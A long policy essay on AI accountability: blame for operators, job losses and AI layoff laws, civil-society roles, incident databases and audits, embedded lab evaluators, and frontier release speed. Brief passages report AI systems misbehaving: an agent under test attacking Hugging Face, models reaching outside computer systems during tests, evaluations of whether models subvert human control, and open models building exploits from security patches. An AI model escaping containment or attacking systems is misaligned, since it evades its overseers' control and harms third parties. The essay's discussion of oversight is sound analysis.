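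Madeleine Clare Elish, an American researcher, calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to trust the automation.

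The driver did neglect a real task, and supervisors can deserve blame. But an employer that assigns the task also decides how many cases each person checks, how long they have and whether they can stop the system. For a high-risk system, a fair inquiry would ask whether the supplier and the deployer had met their oversight duties under the AI Act before blaming the supervisor. In an OECD survey that the European Parliament cites, 28% of managers named unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a concern about their algorithmic management tools.

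### Why job loss is missing from risk registers

Risk frameworks are designed to find ways a system could fail, but buyers often intend a system to cut jobs. The bank's risk register would list misdirected cards, while the staff savings from the card agent would appear in the business case. The manager who proposed the agent may have promised fewer clerks as its main benefit.

The expected-loss formula, p × L, covers only harm from a failure, which has probability p. Suppose the bank will cut 20 clerks if the agent works, and each will lose £15,000 in earnings over the next year, or £300,000 together. This loss occurs when the system succeeds, so its expected size is

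(1 − p) × £300,000

If the project has a 10% chance of failing, the clerks' expected loss is £270,000. If better testing lowers that chance to 5%, their expected loss rises to £285,000, because good risk management makes the project more likely to succeed and the clerks lose money when it does.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broad enough to include the clerks, because it counts damage to a person's economic opportunity as harm. But its list of recommended outcomes has no specific entry for layoffs, and none of the twelve risks in its 2024 profile for generative AI is job loss. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer, because it requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and its guidance mentions employment opportunities and the protection needs of workers. But the standard does not say how much job loss is acceptable, so the bank could record that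 20 people would lose their jobs, dismiss them, and still meet this requirement.

A bank's risk assessment of an AI agent may reasonably leave out the agent's effect on jobs. A risk officer can judge whether the agent identifies callers reliably, but has no special authority to decide whether the bank should employ fewer people. That decision is for the board and legislators to make, and for the bank to negotiate with staff. But an assessment that finds no problems could give the false impression that somebody has already considered the workers.

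### Call centres and first jobs

Call centres are among the workplaces where AI could most easily replace staff. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, estimates that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The firm's 70 quarterly readings go back to 2009, and only the last eight show a fall from a year earlier.

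In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the cause could be AI or other changes specific to call centres, such as customers using apps instead of ringing. Among workers in these countries who changed jobs, 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), software or data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

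The Philippine outsourcing industry, however, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) also reports rising call-centre employment overseas. The Philippine total includes much more than call centres, and companies may be moving calls abroad while also automating them. Both would reduce jobs in rich countries, where Revelio Labs found that the decline began.

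Evidence on people starting their careers is stronger because researchers can compare workers within the same firm. In an August 2025 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After allowing for changes affecting each firm as a whole, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

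Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University studied 285,000 American firms in 2025 and identified those that had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer people. Firms that seek such specialists may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

In a November 2026 study, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and the organisation RAISE US also found reduced hiring. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries with widespread AI use, but barely changed across the wider economy. The researchers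 caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The shortfall is also only about 4.5% of the predicted total, so a slightly different trend line would change it a lot.

Some careful studies found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours, and in a 2025 paper they ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution examined the mix of American occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found no discernible disruption.

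These results are compatible with the Stanford findings. The Danish study covered people who already had jobs, so it would largely miss people who were not hired, and a fall in employment among workers in their early twenties hardly changes the mix of occupations in a whole country. Both studies also used data from before the agents of 2026. The research suggests that AI has reduced some openings for beginners, but not yet that it has caused widespread unemployment.

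### Layoff notices and the problem of attribution

Several American states want employers to say when AI causes layoffs. California already requires workplaces with at least 75 staff to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days. Under Senate Bill 951, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must give the number and type of jobs, the tasks that the employer will automate and the kind of system. SB 951 sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

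Earlier, stronger versions of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice, given displaced workers at larger firms first claim on other jobs with the employer, and made employers report when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. The final law only orders a study of such hiring decisions, due by January 2028. Yet the employment research suggests that reduced hiring is the main way AI has affected jobs so far.

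*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York has asked employers about AI in layoff notices since 2025, and that no notice cited it in the following year. Over the first eleven months of 2026, the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts for which AI was cited as a reason, or 21% of all cuts. The difference may partly reflect incentives, because citing AI makes a company sound efficient to investors but invites questions from a labour department. Neither source reliably measures how many jobs AI has eliminated.

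New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI and hiring (Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). In August, supporters were still urging the governor to sign it. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed that companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Connecticut already requires employers to address AI in their layoff notices, Giella reports.

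Even an honest employer may be unable to give a single correct figure for the jobs it lost to AI. Suppose a bank's call centre has 1,000 clerks. A new banking app removes 20% of calls, and an AI agent handles 25% of the calls that people still make, so the bank then needs 600 clerks. If the bank counts the app first, it attributes 200 lost jobs to each, but if it counts the agent first, it attributes 250 to the agent and 150 to the app. Both calculations are correct, so a charge of £10,000 for each job lost to AI could come to £2 million or £2.5 million.

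Suppose also that 150 clerks leave every year and the bank stops replacing them. It would reach 600 clerks in less than three years without dismissing anyone. The people harmed would be applicants who never learned that the jobs would have existed, and none could show that the bank would have hired them. A duty to compensate requires an identifiable victim and cause, which this kind of job loss lacks.

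European law partly avoids the problem. A 1998 EU directive requires employers planning large-scale redundancies to consult workers' representatives on ways to avoid them or soften their effects. The duty applies whatever the reason for the cuts, so nobody has to decide whether AI was to blame. It doesn't help the applicants, because it covers only redundancies.

### What unions have negotiated

Unions can obtain terms that no statute provides. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America agreed with Hollywood studios that a company could not require a writer to use AI and had to disclose when it gave a writer AI-generated material. AI output could not count as literary material, which protected writers' credits and pay. The agreement ran until May 2026 and allowed writers to use AI with the company's consent.

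In late 2023, Las Vegas hospitality workers reached five-year contracts with large casino companies that cover job loss caused by technology. A worker who loses a job this way receives $2,000 for each year of service and can seek a job in another department. The employer that chose the technology pays, and the union can dispute the employer's account of why a job ended.

Such agreements fit particular workplaces better than a general law can, but they cover few people. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and young people who have not yet found a job are not represented in the negotiations. California's SB 947 lets a collective agreement replace the law's rules on automated dismissal if the agreement explicitly waives them and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. European unions want a legal minimum in addition to collective agreements. industriAll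 Europe, a federation of industrial unions, has demanded rules based on a "human in control" principle.

### Employers, developers or the state

One argument for making employers pay is that they decide whether to replace people, and they keep much of the saving. A bank that owed each dismissed clerk £15,000 might retrain some of them instead. But the bank could avoid the charge by blaming the app for the dismissals, or by not replacing clerks who leave. A new bank that never hired any clerks would pay nothing and could undercut the old one. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, although neither makes employers pay for displacement.

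A levy on developers would reach companies that profit from automation across the whole economy. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model should go to the government for redistribution. If the bank's agent uses £100,000 of model services a year, the levy raises £3,000, compared with the 20 clerks' lost earnings of £300,000. The total across the economy could be large because customers who displace nobody would pay too. The main objection is that a hospital that uses AI to see more patients would pay the same rate as a bank that uses it to cut staff. Companies that run downloadable models on their own machines might pay nothing.

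The state can help people without establishing why they lost their jobs. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would extend unemployment benefits to more kinds of workers and raise the usual maximum from 26 weeks to 52 when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Taxpayers would then bear a cost that companies created. Because the extra weeks would depend on the overall unemployment rate, a clerk in a shrinking occupation might get none while the rest of the economy prospered. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, would instead use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, though not every former clerk would want or be able to do that work.

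The laboratories' own proposals mostly combine taxes on AI with public spending. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for different degrees of disruption. It included grants for training workers, aid for displaced people, taxes on computing or on model output, and national funds that would own stakes in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in a 2021 essay that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund that would pay every adult. Private landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land.

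These proposals would cost the laboratories money only if legislators adopted them, and much of the funding would come from other taxpayers. The laboratories can fairly reply that one company paying alone would lose customers to competitors while barely helping the people displaced. A compulsory levy that financed unemployment benefits would remove that disadvantage, and nobody would have to prove that AI had ended a particular job. But an employer that retrained its clerks would pay the same levy as one that dismissed them, so legislators would also have to require notice, consultation or severance pay to give employers a reason to keep people.

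## What civil society is asked to do, and with what powers

Unions bargain for some of the workers AI affects, but cardholders and rejected loan applicants rarely have anyone to do this for them. Frameworks and laws often leave civil society to speak for these people and to check companies' claims. Civil society organisations do five main jobs, mostly without the power to make anyone act on the results.

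| Job | Access | Authority | Money | Product | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to write standards | Drafts and meetings | To comment, rarely to vote | Mostly their own; EU funds for a few groups | Comments and proposed wording | Drafters, who can reject the comments |
| Speaking for affected people | Public records and what people tell them | Usually none | Grants and donations | Reports, testimony, campaigns | Usually nobody |
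| Recording incidents | Press reports and submissions | None | Donations and volunteers' time | Public databases | Nobody |
| Testing systems | Public products, or what a developer agrees to show | Whatever the developer's contract grants | Grants, sometimes fees | Test results and reviews | Nobody, unless a contract or law says so |
| Bringing complaints and lawsuits | Victims' evidence, and disclosure in court | A legal right to complain or sue, in some places | Donations and occasional awards of costs | Complaints and judgments | Regulators and courts, then the losing party |

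### Writing codes and standards

Developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Article 56 of the Act gives civil society organisations a lesser role than developers in this process. The AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations "may support the process".

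Participants had from 14 to 28 November 2024 to comment on the first draft, from 19 December to 15 January on the second, and 19 days in March on the third. A large laboratory could pass each draft to its lawyers and engineers, but a charity with one AI specialist would have had to put other work aside three times in five months, once over Christmas.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that developers had their own workshops with the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for other people's. The Commission held that the code was mainly addressed to developers and that everyone could comment in writing on each draft. Drafters do need to learn from developers what is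 technically possible, but that is a stronger reason for meeting developers than for giving them more time than the people the code should protect.

The groups also objected to the content. The third draft made it optional for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which had been mandatory. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in March 2025 because it thought the draft did too little to protect reliable information. The drafters relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most capable models. The final code requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, which partly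 addresses the groups' objections.

A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes the technical standards for high-risk systems. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of 143 committee members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Standards officials can reply that the process is open to anyone who joins through a national body, and that the committee has a group working on inclusiveness. The EU also funds a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment. These organisations can comment on drafts, but the national bodies vote on the final text.

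American groups have even less formal standing, because NIST can invite comments and then ignore them. Data & Society, a New York research institute, asked NIST in its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) to involve historically marginalised communities before companies deploy generative AI. It also pointed out that an independent auditor hired by a customer must negotiate access with the developer, since contracts rarely provide for it and regulations do not require it. NIST cannot order a developer to open its systems, but Data & Society suggested that it could write template terms for access.

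### Speaking for people who were not asked

The AI Act does not require a bank to consult applicants when it assesses how a loan agent could affect their rights. An explanatory passage in the Act says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

Groups that speak for affected people may also disagree about what those people need. After the card theft, a privacy group might want the bank to delete call recordings quickly, while a consumer group might want it to keep them so that victims can prove what happened. Cardholders did not elect either group. Data & Society recommends surveys, focus groups and representative panels, which would at least let a group check whether the people it speaks for share its views.

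The case of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, shows what a group can achieve with public records. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a non-profit law firm, analysed 21 months of Chicago's records and found that 89% of alerts led police to no gun crime. The manufacturer disputed the analysis, but the city's inspector general reported a similar result that August. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending the contract. The lawyers supplied evidence, but a politician had to make the decision, which took three years.

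### Three ways of recording incidents

McGregor (2026) explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* why the AI Incident Database uses the word "incident". "Accident" or "malfunction" would leave out intentional harm, and a "vulnerability" is not an event. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, and several of them may concern the same incident. The database is one of three well-known public collections, each of which would treat the stolen-card case slightly differently.

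| Record | Who runs it | How it collects cases | What it counts | The stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit | Anyone can submit a report, and people review it | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Counts, even if the bank blocks the card in time |
| AIAAIC repository | A volunteer project that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019 | Contributors gather cases from public sources | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Counts, and so could a public row about the agent before any theft |
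| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | The OECD, an organisation of governments | Software finds and sorts news articles | Incidents, where AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could | An incident if somebody loses money, a hazard if the bank prevents it |

All three databases depend heavily on the press, so they miss most harms that no journalist hears about. If newspapers report one in 1,000 of the incidents from the fault that causes 400 a year across 2,000 firms, the databases would record an average of 0.4 cases a year, and the chance that they record none in a given year is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. Even one recorded case would look like an isolated theft.

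The databases miss some kinds of cases more often than others. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous company's chatbot insulting a student than about a credit union refusing loans. A refused applicant may not know that software was involved, and harms reported only in less widely spoken languages are easier to miss. Articles rarely give the model version, so a developer may be unable to find the fault. Researchers can still use the databases to study harms that companies did not disclose, as Allmendinger and colleagues did.

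Trends are also hard to interpret. If recorded incidents rise from 100 to 150 while AI use triples, incidents per use have halved. If journalists lose interest, the count falls even though the harm continues. McGregor compares the problem to measuring car safety per mile travelled, since self-driving cars are becoming more common while each mile is becoming safer. McGregor's group is trying to estimate both harm and exposure, which it describes as currently possible but very difficult.

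No company has to respond to an entry in these databases. McGregor notes that companies need accident records to improve their products, but that the same records can be used against them in product liability cases. Governments also have a reason to collect such records, because they use AI extensively. The database relies on volunteers and donations, and McGregor's presentation ended with an appeal for money and researchers.

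### What happened after Gender Shades

Researchers can also test a product that anyone can buy, without the maker's permission. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through three companies' programs for identifying a person's gender. The programs made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies.

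| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it, and each reduced its overall error rate. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, had much higher error rates, which suggests that public naming made a difference. This is not proof, because nobody had tested those two companies at the start, so they might also have been improving. The three named companies might also have updated their software anyway. But the improvement was largest for the group that the audit had highlighted, as one would expect if the companies were responding to it.

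Later evidence is mixed. In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software and IBM left the general facial recognition business, but this was during the protests over George Floyd's murder, so the audits were only part of the pressure. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, reviewed audits by academics, journalists, civil society and others, and found that only some led to accountability. A company may also fix only what an auditor measured. More accurate facial recognition is fairer in one respect, but it also improves surveillance, which many of the same campaigners oppose.

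A legal duty to publish audits has not guaranteed results either. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports. The law lets employers judge whether their tools are covered, so the students could not tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or exempt.

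### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers usually see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while only the laboratory's staff are using it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from an agent that OpenAI was still testing. Risk also depends on the laboratory's procedures, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo Research does external testing and so benefits from demand for it, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

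In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach competitors. One person told Reuters that the information a laboratory considers secret can be the same information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

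Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit evaluator, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of these arrangements, using details from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

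| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; Anthropic pledged continuing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Four agreed questions about whether models subvert human control | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models, at least one of them internal |
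| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using conversations with staff | Editorial control, but no results about internal-only models |

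*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation of OpenAI's restriction on conversations. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, but an employee could still tell the assessors about a failure without the public learning what it was.

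OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, since the laboratory needs time to repair it. It is harder to justify if the laboratory releases the model in the meantime, because customers would buy the model without knowing about the finding.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce can request further access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends. In return, Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete findings, including material withheld from the public, will go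 to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The terms also differ between evaluators at the same company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic approves reports from new evaluators, so not every evaluator has METR's freedom to publish.

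Accenture and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, are both commercial firms. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Contract work can make a model safer, but it is a poor substitute for public oversight.

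### Whether the evaluators can disagree

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an evaluator with limited rights can still publish criticism. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review probably improved the document, but a better report does not necessarily make a model safer.

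In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but, unlike Anthropic, found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could judge how far to trust the published version.

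*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Anthropic has compared its evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they can call on a regulator that can impose penalties.

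Gyges is right about authority, but METR has published disagreements, which is evidence against the stronger claim that it makes no difference. The lack of settled methods may be a more lasting problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there is no agreed way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with an employee's access and full freedom to publish would have to rely partly on judgment.

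The EU code of practice puts outside evaluators in a somewhat stronger position. Signatories with the most capable models commit to having independent outsiders test those models in many cases, and to giving enough outside evaluators free access after release. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did. Signatories also keep considerable discretion over which outsiders qualify.

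### Complaints that somebody has to answer

Litigation is the only task civil society is asked to do that can lead to a court order. In 2018 a coalition of civil society groups and a trade union sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to find people likely to commit benefit fraud. The state did not reveal how the risk model worked, and this counted against it. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify the system.

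European data protection law allows a non-profit to complain on a person's behalf, and the data protection authority must report progress on the complaint within three months. Under the AI Act, any person or organisation can complain to the national authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right under the Act to a decision. Approved consumer organisations can also ask a court to stop breaches that harm consumers collectively.

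A complaint can work even if the regulator takes no public action. The American company HireVue sold software that scored job applicants partly on their facial movements. The privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the facial analysis. HireVue said the feature added little to its predictions, but the complaint had at least given the company another reason to drop it.

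Lack of money limits this work more than the law does. A group that can afford only one case must choose between, say, a loan applicant who was refused and a cardholder who was robbed, and will probably take the one more likely to set a precedent. Where only an attorney general can sue, as under Colorado's new law, a group can do no more than send in evidence.

### Responsibility without control

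Suppose a consumer group has received ten complaints that the bank's card agent accepts half-right answers. The group cannot rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. Blaming the group for the next theft would hold the party with the least control responsible for a failure that the bank, the software firm or the laboratory could have prevented. But if the group had promised to forward complaints and left them unread, people could fairly blame it for that.

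Financial auditors bear more responsibility than this without running the companies they audit. A client, and sometimes an investor, can sue them over a careless audit. Auditors also have a legal right to see the accounts, recognised standards to follow, and fees that pay for insurance. AI evaluators have few of these. Transluce could reasonably be held responsible for an error in a test it ran, but not for a danger in a model that OpenAI did not let it examine. An evaluator's responsibility should extend no further than its access, so public lists of refused requests for access are important.

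Watching and pressing give a civil society group no control, but they can change what other parties are responsible for. If the bank and its suppliers do nothing after the consumer group publishes its ten complaints, or after an incident database records them, they will find it much harder to answer a claim of carelessness by arguing that the eleventh theft was unforeseeable.

### Unpaid work and independence

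Critics can object that these arrangements move work from companies to unpaid groups. If each of the AI Incident Database's 6,173 reports took half an hour to review, the total would be about 3,090 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Laboratories can use the results for free to improve products they sell. In consultations on standards, charities are also asked for expert advice that a company would buy from a consultant. The groups with the least money, which often represent the people most exposed to harm, are the most likely to drop out.

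The usual argument for using outsiders is that they do not depend on the companies they examine. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. An evaluator that relied on an AI company for half its income would have a reason to soften an unwelcome finding, even if its contract guaranteed the right to publish.

Paid evaluators can still be independent, which depends more on who chooses them and who can stop the money. American national banks pay fees to the federal office that supervises them, but a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings cannot withhold its fee or hire a different regulator. Laboratories could similarly pay a compulsory levy into a fund whose managers, not the laboratories, would choose the evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded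 evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public money would make evaluators dependent on governments, which can also cut off a critic, so evaluators would be safer with several sources of income.

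## Whether these arrangements suit fast-moving frontier systems

Outside evaluators work in only a handful of laboratories. For most AI systems, the main protection is still the organisation that uses them, which ranks its own risks and relies on its own staff to manage them. This suits products that change slowly and mostly affect the organisation's own customers and workers. Frontier systems change within months and can harm people with no connection to the organisation. Four tests show how well voluntary triage and local risk functions cope:

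- Speed: can risk staff review a system before a new version replaces it?
- Visibility: can they see the dangers they are supposed to manage?
- Scale: does an organisation's own risk tolerance put a sensible limit on harm to others?
- Place: does anyone manage risk where the harm begins?

### Speed: a new leading model every 45 days

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. By mid-2026, no later model had led for much more than three months. The lead changed four times in the half-year to June 2026, by the dates that Epoch AI gives:

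| Leading model | Developer | Release | Days since the previous leader's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 47 |

The average interval is 45 days. A customer that stays with one supplier faces a similar pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May.

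Suppose the software firm behind the bank's card agent switches to each new leading model on the day of its release. If the bank's risk team reviews the agent once a year, its review will be up to date for about 45 days, or 12% of the year.

A model update can make a deployer's earlier test results out of date. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer calls, and staff posing as thieves make 600 calls without obtaining a card. The bank can then be 95% confident that such calls succeed less than 0.5% of the time (3 divided by 600, a standard approximation). After an update, that figure applies only to the old model. The new model may resist thieves better or worse, and the bank cannot tell which without repeating the test.

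National guidance changes much more slowly than frontier models do. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) came out about seven weeks before GPT-4, and NIST was still working on the framework's first revision in August 2026.

Statutes change even more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for loan agents don't begin until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. A bank can change its own practice in a week. If each impostor call takes ten minutes, a test of 600 calls takes 100 hours, and repeating it for eight updates a year would take 800 hours, or roughly half of one employee's time. The bank could also keep using the old model while it tests the new one, because laboratories commonly leave earlier versions available to business customers for some months.

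Developers can also change voluntary practices faster than legislatures can change the law. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to outside computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the end of August the company had paused and restarted its cybersecurity tests, installed software that blocks attempted escapes, and asked every outside organisation running such tests on its unreleased models to adopt new precautions.

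The speed at which these systems change is therefore a stronger argument against reviewing them on a fixed schedule than against voluntary risk management. A bank could instead review its agent whenever the model, the instructions or the agent's permissions change. But it first has to learn about the change, which usually depends on its contract. And although a manager can add tests quickly, one in a hurry can drop them just as quickly.

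### Visibility: what deployers cannot test and developers cannot recall

The bank can test whether callers fool its agent, but it cannot easily find out whether the underlying model could discover unknown flaws in other companies' software or help someone make a weapon. Evaluators who measure such abilities often use versions with reduced safeguards. Anthropic gives these versions to cybersecurity evaluators and a small group of early partners. Its generally released models have filters that block prohibited requests, so a bank running the same tests on them would mostly be measuring the filters.

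Defenders of local risk management can argue that the bank doesn't need this information. Answering calls about stolen cards doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and the laboratory can investigate that danger once for all its customers. This is a good argument as long as the laboratory does investigate and keeps control of the model.

A developer gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot see who uses the copies, and it cannot fix or withdraw them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

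In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January.

In cybersecurity the gap seems somewhat wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

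If these gaps persist, a dangerous ability that a laboratory finds in its newest closed model could be available to download within four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. A bank's risk function has no influence over a criminal who downloads such a model.

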